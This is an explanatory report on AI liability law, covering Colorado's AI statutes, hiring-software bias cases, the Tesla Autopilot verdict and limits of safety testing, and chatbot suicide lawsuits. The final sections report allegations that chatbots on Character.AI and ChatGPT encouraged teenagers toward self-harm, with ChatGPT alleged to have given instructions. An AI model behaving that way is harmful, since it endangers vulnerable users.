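The 2024 Act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term included unlawful differences in how a system affected groups, even if nobody intended them.

Developers had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system for performance and discrimination before offering it. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and carry out an impact assessment at least once a year, although many with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. A company that followed the Act's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care.

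The Act already included a duty to explain when Colorado removed the duty of care. A deployer that turned someone down had to give the principal reasons, including how much the system had contributed to the decision.

### Why Colorado replaced it

Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations about its effects on innovation and competition, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. Companies faced the cost of annual assessments and risk programmes. Legislators postponed the Act's start to June 2026 while they tried to agree on changes. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the replacement as years in the making.

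In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act. It argued that the law violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI also called the Act unconstitutionally vague. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, published by Mealey's, lists "algorithmic discrimination" among the terms the company considered poorly defined. The US Justice Department joined the challenge, arguing that liability for unequal effects "compels discrimination" because developers would have to distort their models' outputs to avoid it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

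The complaint about vagueness is only partly convincing. Courts have applied a standard of reasonable care to manufacturers for more than a century, and the Act listed steps that would help a company show it had met the standard. But a developer could reasonably be unsure how large a difference between groups it had to correct, because the Act gave no number.

On 27 April the court paused enforcement at the request of both sides, who expected the legislature to change the law. The order required xAI to request an injunction or file an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting implementing rules or a new law, according to HR Dive. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot now that the discrimination duties are gone. However, the case was continuing in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine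 warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could delay the new law.

### What developers must tell deployers

The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, so it would not apply to an FDA-cleared sepsis alarm.

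Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a developer that sells a system for such decisions must give each deployer:

- a statement of its intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using and monitoring it and, where applicable, for human review
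- the information the deployer reasonably needs to explain decisions to people

The developer must also report significant updates. It may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the deployer that it is withholding something. It does not have to hand over source code or model weights.

The word "known" is a weakness in this list. A developer that tests its model and finds that older applicants score badly has to disclose this limitation, but one that never runs the test may have nothing to disclose. The 2024 Act discouraged this ignorance because it also covered risks that a developer could reasonably have foreseen. The law firm Davis Polk confirms that the new law omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments.

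### What deployers must tell people

A deployer must give notice before it uses the technology, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer must provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

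The person can also correct false information about themselves, though not a score or prediction, and ask a trained employee to reconsider the decision. That employee must look at the underlying evidence, have access to the main factors behind the system's output and have the power to overturn the decision. The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The statute requires a description of the system's role, but does not expressly require the reasons for the decision. The attorney general tried to fill this gap with draft rules in August. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required deployers to give the principal reasons and any score they had relied on. In one example, an employer tells a software developer that she missed a promotion because of her performance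 evaluations and her result in a technical assessment. Like the recipient of an American lender's letter, she would not learn what results she needed.

The draft also said that a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the decision. This would clearly answer the question left open in CK's case, because a company that cannot explain an opaque model would not be allowed to use it for these decisions. Inaccurate feature attribution would also become a legal problem for employers. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips thought the draft went well beyond the statute, and the attorney general revised it before adopting final rules on 19 November.

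The final rules also address a loophole in which an employer could have a recruiter look at each score, then claim that the recruiter decided independently. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision process. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence on matters such as what else the recruiter considered and whether they had the authority to disagree.

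Businesses opposed an October version of this presumption. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a recruiter can independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That can happen, but the employer is much better placed than the applicant to prove that it did.

Consumer groups had the opposite concern. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the October draft a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

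### One applicant under both laws

Suppose a 52-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at a company in Denver with 200 employees. The company uses another firm's software to score applications from 0 to 100, and interviews applicants who score above 60. She scores 48, and the company rejects her.

The software has made two mistakes. It has the wrong end date for her last job, so it treats her as having been out of work for two years. It also gives lower scores to people who earned their qualifications long ago, which puts older applicants at a disadvantage even when they are just as good at the job.

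| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the rejection | Principal reasons and the software's contribution | The software's role; the August draft rules added principal reasons |
| The wrong date | She could correct it | She can correct it |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Lower scores for older applicants | The developer and employer had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination | No new duty to look for it |

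Either law could help her correct the wrong date. If she learns that the software counted a two-year gap against her, she can send proof of when she left her job and ask the company to reconsider. The explanation is useful because she knows something about herself that the company got wrong.

She is unlikely to discover the second mistake from her rejection letter, because "Your qualifications are not recent enough" might sound reasonable and she cannot see how other people scored. Under the 2024 Act, the employer's annual assessment should have considered whether the software disadvantaged older people. The Act did not entitle her to see this assessment, but the attorney general could have demanded it. The employer also had to notify the attorney general if it discovered that the system had caused discrimination.

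Under the new law, the employer might never look for the pattern. The change from a duty of care to a duty to explain therefore harms the applicant most where she is least able to protect herself. Employers and developers still have a moral duty to look, and the test is technically simple if they know applicants' ages, because they can compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar experience.

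### Who enforces the law and who pays

The bookkeeper cannot sue over a violation of the new law's disclosure rules, because only the attorney general can enforce them. If a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can sue. This 60-day rule does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. This suggests that legislators did not expect many investigations.

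A person affected by a decision can still sue for discrimination under other laws. In a case under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had, for example, intended, advertised or agreed to.

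The new law also voids contract clauses that protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own discriminatory conduct. Without this rule, a large software company could make small employers cover its losses. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. This rule may do more to encourage testing than the disclosure duties, because a developer that expects to pay for discrimination has a reason to look for it. That incentive depends on applicants finding enough evidence to sue.

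### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The employer remains responsible even if a vendor commissioned the audit.

The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

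impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level for discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The employer might then face a claim under other laws.

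The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would not have helped the bookkeeper. It also does not measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, so a tool that selected candidates at random would probably get excellent impact ratios.

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

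The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without an audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The good ratios are equally hard to interpret, because an employer with a bad result has an obvious reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

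The city has done little to find out whether companies comply with the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

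Mandatory tests can therefore achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether they need to test, a bad result has no consequences, and the regulator waits for complaints. Applicants rarely complain about software they don't know exists. Colorado's broader definition and its presumption about scores would help limit companies' discretion over whether to test, but Colorado no longer requires a test.

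California gives employers a different incentive. Its rules on automated decisions, which also apply from January 2027, generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for some hiring tools that work for their purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers will have difficulty defending their use of this exception without test results. But the rules apply only to systems that make decisions without meaningful human involvement, so they will not cover many hiring tools.

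### Testing under older laws

A regulator may not need a special AI law to require testing. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that used AI models to assess applicants. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had broken existing consumer protection and fair lending law by failing to test its models for unequal effects on different groups.

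One disputed factor was the average default rate at an applicant's college. This rate may help predict repayment, but using it also penalizes careful borrowers for other former students' defaults. The attorney general alleged that it disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and allegedly gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

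Earnest could have truthfully told an applicant in a letter that her college counted against her without revealing the effect on Black and Hispanic applicants as a group. The settlement required Earnest to set up a system for overseeing its models, including regular testing for unfair outcomes.

No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement does not bind other lenders. Federal claims in a similar case would be harder to prove now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from its lending rules. But Massachusetts can still enforce its own law, so a lender there would be unwise to assume it need not test its models.

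### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday, a large supplier. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

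Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer and did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law could apply to Workday directly if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. Otherwise, companies might avoid that law by giving the work to a vendor.

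In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had said in a court filing that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

A case against the vendor can bring together evidence that no single employer has. One company may reject too few older applicants to establish a pattern, but a vendor's records can cover thousands of companies. A court can also order the vendor to hand over documents that it would never send to a rejected applicant. But such a case takes years, and it can't start until somebody suspects discrimination.

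Colorado's new law might make that easier because the Denver bookkeeper can ask which company developed the software that scored her. If she finds that people over 40 are already suing that company, she has a better reason to suspect the score than her rejection letter gives her.

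## A fatal crash and the limits of testing: Tesla's Autopilot

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

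McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. There was no separate deployer, so the dispute was about how to divide responsibility between the developer and the driver.

### What the car detected

Most of the facts were undisputed, according to Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial ruling, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Autopilot is a "Level 2" system on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which means the driver must watch the road at all times. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 miles per hour on this road, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

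The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

McGee admitted that he had been looking down and that it was his job to stop at the sign. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

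### The claims against Tesla

The plaintiffs' experts criticised three parts of the design, including where it let drivers use Autopilot. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering function as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but the software let McGee engage it on a two-lane country road with a junction at the end. General Motors already prevented drivers from using its system, Super Cruise, outside suitable roads, and a Tesla expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same.

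Another issue was how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention, which it did by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. It detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was looking for his phone. In three months he had also had 23 "strikeouts", in which the system shut him out for ignoring its warnings. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car into park and then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot. Whatever the law required, Tesla had a moral duty to do more, because it had this record and other people on the road could not know about the risk.

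The experts' remaining criticism was that the car had detected the obstacles without braking or sounding an alarm.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had not adequately warned drivers. They cited a 2016 advertisement saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

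No evidence showed that McGee had seen the advertisement, and he said statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had not influenced his purchase. Judge Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation because Angulo and Benavides had not relied on anything Tesla said. But she let the jury consider the same marketing when deciding whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious to an ordinary buyer, because Tesla had no duty to warn of an obvious danger.

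### Proving a defect without explaining the software

Florida law has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. The risk-utility test requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. The European Union's test for a defect also looks at the safety people are entitled to expect.

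Neither test requires anyone to explain the software. Tesla objected that one expert, Mary Cummings, did not know enough about how Autopilot interacted with the emergency brakes and the collision warning. The plaintiffs called this interaction "opaque" because complex algorithms controlled it, and Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or the brakes had failed on their own. Judge Bloom held that explaining the interaction was "unnecessary", because an expert could compare what the car did with what a reasonable consumer would have expected.

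The other two criticisms required even less knowledge of the software. Anyone can understand that Autopilot worked on a road for which the manual said it was not intended. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended in 2017 that car makers confine such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to check drivers' attention. Tesla could foresee a distracted driver on the wrong kind of road without being able to trace every output of its vision system, so Bathaee's worry that the makers of a black box cannot foresee what it will do has little force here.

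Opacity could still matter if the only complaint was that the software misread a scene, because the plaintiff might be able to show that the car behaved badly but struggle to show which design would have been safer.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Stempel, in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, breaks down what Tesla has to pay:

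| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, split between them | $200 million |

It was the first verdict by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in such crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla. Tesla could therefore owe $243 million or nothing for the same design, depending on whether the crash killed a bystander or the driver.

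Tesla (2025) asked the court to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 would have prevented it. It also said that the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury by citing other accidents and Musk's predictions about future technology, and by falsely accusing Tesla of covering up the crash data. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

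Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending.

The punitive damages are the part of the verdict most likely to be reduced. Florida law reserves them for conduct as blameworthy as manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, *Banner*. Judge Bloom treated Benavides's case differently because its record contained evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have avoided it, as other makers had. Tesla also argues that a Florida statute limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about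 $128 million, and that the Constitution permits no more than the compensation itself.

The verdict may not lead to many others. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about a driver who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California, as IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports. The terms are confidential. Settlements compensate families sooner, but they keep evidence about how a developer tested its system from coming out at trial.

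### Features that competitors do not have

The strongest opposition to the verdict is about what it could require of other manufacturers. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three technologies that were not customary in the industry in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, cameras that watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Under Florida law, a design is judged by what was known when the product was built. The groups warn that companies will add no safety features if adding one obliges them to add several more.

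This objection applies most strongly to the brakes. Tesla said its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked car, and that no other car on sale could have stopped here. Braking for objects outside the lane is also risky, because a car that brakes for a harmless object may be hit from behind.

It is much weaker for the limits on where Autopilot works. At least one competitor already had such limits, and Tesla only needed to make its software enforce the ones in its own manual. Compliance with industry standards is evidence that a product is not defective, but in Florida it is not conclusive. This seems right, since otherwise an industry could protect itself from liability by agreeing to do very little.

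Causation was a harder problem for the plaintiffs. Drivers dropped their phones and ran stop signs long before Autopilot existed, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have done the same without it. The plaintiffs had no study showing that drivers who use Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often. They argued that Autopilot made such behaviour more likely by encouraging drivers to relax, and the jury accepted that this was a substantial cause of the crash.

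Tesla responds that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If Autopilot prevents many more deaths than it causes, that is a good reason to keep it on the road, but not to let drivers use it everywhere. Finding out whether it does, however, takes a great deal of driving.

### How many miles a test needs

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of a fatal failure on every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, a statistician can look for the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

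(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3 in 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the calculation is:

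n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. If nobody died, the developer could say with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers on average, including those who are drunk or half asleep.

Even a good system would probably fail this test. One that was exactly twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The developer could plan a longer test that allows for some deaths:

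| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Less serious events are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock used a figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which reduces the required distance to about 4 million miles. But a system that causes fewer minor injuries does not necessarily cause fewer deaths. It might be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions in traffic and still drive straight through a junction at 62 miles per hour.

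### When the miles do not count

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a hundred cars drive the same route every day, they mostly repeat the same test, and the millionth mile provides much less information than the first thousand did. Every car also runs the same software, so a flaw that appears at one unlit junction may appear at all similar junctions. If the test cars never encountered such a junction, their clean record is little evidence that the software can handle one safely.

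The figure of 275 million miles without a death also assumes that the test roads are like the roads where people will use the system. Tesla published a safety report that purported to show that cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it. But this comparison can mislead if drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer deaths per mile, and take over when the driving becomes difficult. A fair comparison would use the human death rate on the same kinds of roads. If that rate were half the national average, the developer would need about 550 million miles without a death, and the result still would not apply to the road where Benavides died.

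Results from a Level 2 system measure the software and the driver together. When an attentive driver corrects the software's mistakes, the software looks safer than it is, so results from such drivers may not apply to someone like McGee.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Suppose a developer drives 275 million miles without a death, installs an update, and drives another 25 million without one. The new version's record gives an upper bound of 3 in 25 million, or 12 deaths per 100 million miles, about eleven times the human average. The developer can count the earlier miles only if it has good reason to believe the update made nothing worse. This is hard to show for an opaque model, because retraining it to recognise parked cars may change how it responds to something else.

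A company with many customers can collect miles much faster. If a million cars each drove 20 miles a day with the system on, they would cover 275 million miles in two weeks. This could solve much of the problem with updates, but the company would learn whether the new version was safe by exposing the public to it.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Computer scientists faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about systems such as aircraft controls, for which engineers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running one copy of the system.

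One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them together. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming the failures were independent enough would require the same impossibly long test. The problem would probably be at least as serious for two neural networks trained on similar data.

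Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident a person should be after watching a system work, if they started with no strong opinion about it. Under their assumptions, a system that has run for a time *T* without failing has this chance of running for a further time *t*:

T / (T + t)

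A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without failing. For 99% confidence over the same period, it would need to have run for 99,000 hours without failing. Anyone who wants more confidence than the operating record supports needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

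The limits of testing put opaque models at a disadvantage. Engineers can trust a bridge beyond the loads they have tested because they understand why it stands up. If nobody understands a model well enough to say how it will behave in new conditions, its developer has to rely much more on the test record. London's argument that good trials can replace an explanation is therefore stronger for a treatment that often succeeds or fails than for a system that should very rarely cause a death.

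Matching human drivers is a less demanding standard than the one for aircraft. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours. Large fleets can gather enough evidence to compare a system with this rate, but only after many people have started using the system.

### What vehicle regulation adds

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve driver-assistance systems before they go on sale, whereas the FDA does approve many medical devices before sale. Developers and regulators instead combine several kinds of evidence, some of it gathered after the sale.

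Simulation lets a developer test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. The developer can simulate the approach to one junction thousands of times, varying the speed, the light and the position of a parked car. This reveals far more about that junction than thousands of miles of empty highway. But engineers can simulate only situations they have thought of or recorded, and a real camera may produce different images from a simulated one. Physical tests can also differ from real conditions. Judge Bloom excluded daylight demonstrations by Tesla's expert from the trial but admitted night tests with vehicles placed side-on, which were closer to the conditions of the crash.

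A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states its claims, gives evidence for each one and explains why the evidence supports it. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out this approach for self-driving vehicles, and some developers of language models now write safety cases too. A safety case for Autopilot would have had to include a claim about where people would use it. A reviewer could then have asked what stopped drivers from using it elsewhere, and the only answer would have been a warning in the manual. But one weak assumption weakens the whole argument, and a developer that writes its own safety case has a reason not to look hard for one.

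Crash reports can reveal what the developer missed. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The regulator no longer had to depend on news reports and complaints to find these crashes. But the reports do not include how many miles the systems drove without crashing, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. A company whose cars transmit data automatically may also report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them.

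If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can require a recall, although manufacturers usually start one themselves under pressure. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that the name "Autopilot" could make drivers trust the system too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, which it could update over the internet. Cummings thought the updated software would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. The recall came more than four years after the crash that killed Benavides, and seven years after federal investigators began examining an earlier fatal Autopilot crash.

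The update still did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, noted 20 crashes in cars that had already received the update. A separate investigation of 3.2 million Teslas concerns how their more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. Electrek describes that investigation as one step away from a forced recall.

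## Chatbots in court as defective products

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose characters imitate parents, girlfriends and people from television shows. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Tesla case, which involved a car running a stop sign, Garcia had to persuade a court that a conversation could result from a defective product.

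According to Quimbee's summary of the case, in his last conversation Sewell asked a character whether she wanted him to come home to her, and she said yes. The reply is harmless when read alone. A filter for dangerous words would have let it through, and no engineer could point to a faulty line of code that produced it.

### What the Garcia order decided

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbots' output as speech. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so she made no finding about what the app did to Sewell.

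On the first argument, Conway concluded that Character A.I. is a product where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). A missing age check would be such a defect, but a character's opinion would not. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

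On the second, she said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", Cheddar reported. She criticized the defendants for not explaining "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to Futurism. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could still raise the First Amendment later. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

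Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four similar ones. The settlement left the order as one trial judge's view, which other courts can follow or ignore.

### Product, service or speech

If a chatbot is a product, an injured person can bring a strict liability claim against any business that sold it, not just the developer. If it is a service, the injured person generally has to prove negligence. If its output is protected speech, the Constitution may block both kinds of claim.

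Courts disagreed about whether software is a product or a service long before chatbots, and Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly settled the question. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. In the litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California ruled that some design features could be products, while a California state judge ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the *Garcia* order as extending the federal judge's approach to chatbots.

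Plaintiffs can also win without settling the question. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Chatbots are awkward to classify as products because people can use their answers either as ideas or as technical tools. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools. The man who was hospitalized after following a chatbot's advice on a dose would compare the answer to a chart, while the developer would compare it to a book. The man's argument seems stronger because he asked for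 a number to act on, though the developer's would be stronger if he had asked for a story or an opinion.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research organisation, argues that Conway got the speech question wrong. Another AEI article quotes Character Technologies' argument that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The critics have a point, because people find ideas in a chatbot's replies. If a court could penalise a developer for any upsetting reply, a government could use the same power to control what chatbots tell people about politics.

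But protecting the replies would not necessarily excuse a developer for failing to check a user's age. Training is harder to classify, because rewarding a model for pleasing people is a developer's design choice that affects users only through the model's words. Conway's distinction between the app and its expressions does not settle whether that choice belongs to the app or to its expressions.

The law professor Eric Goldman expects the order to encourage more lawsuits, whether or not plaintiffs win (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

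### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

They also allege that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They say the company brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google launch by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also say its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Ramakrishnan found similar allegations in many of the other suits against the company. These allegations have not been proven in court.

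OpenAI denied in its answer that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and said that he had a mental illness before he used it. It also said that he had misused ChatGPT, whose terms of use require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to get around the safeguards. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

The referrals could help either side. A jury might conclude that OpenAI had built a reasonable safeguard and Adam ignored it, or that the company's software detected a child in danger more than 100 times and let the conversation continue. The misuse defence has a similar weakness. Manufacturers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a developer can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of use.

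In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases so that a single judge could manage them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, and Adam's father opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases, including any further challenge to the legal validity of the claims, until that judge was appointed. He therefore did not consider whether ChatGPT is a product.

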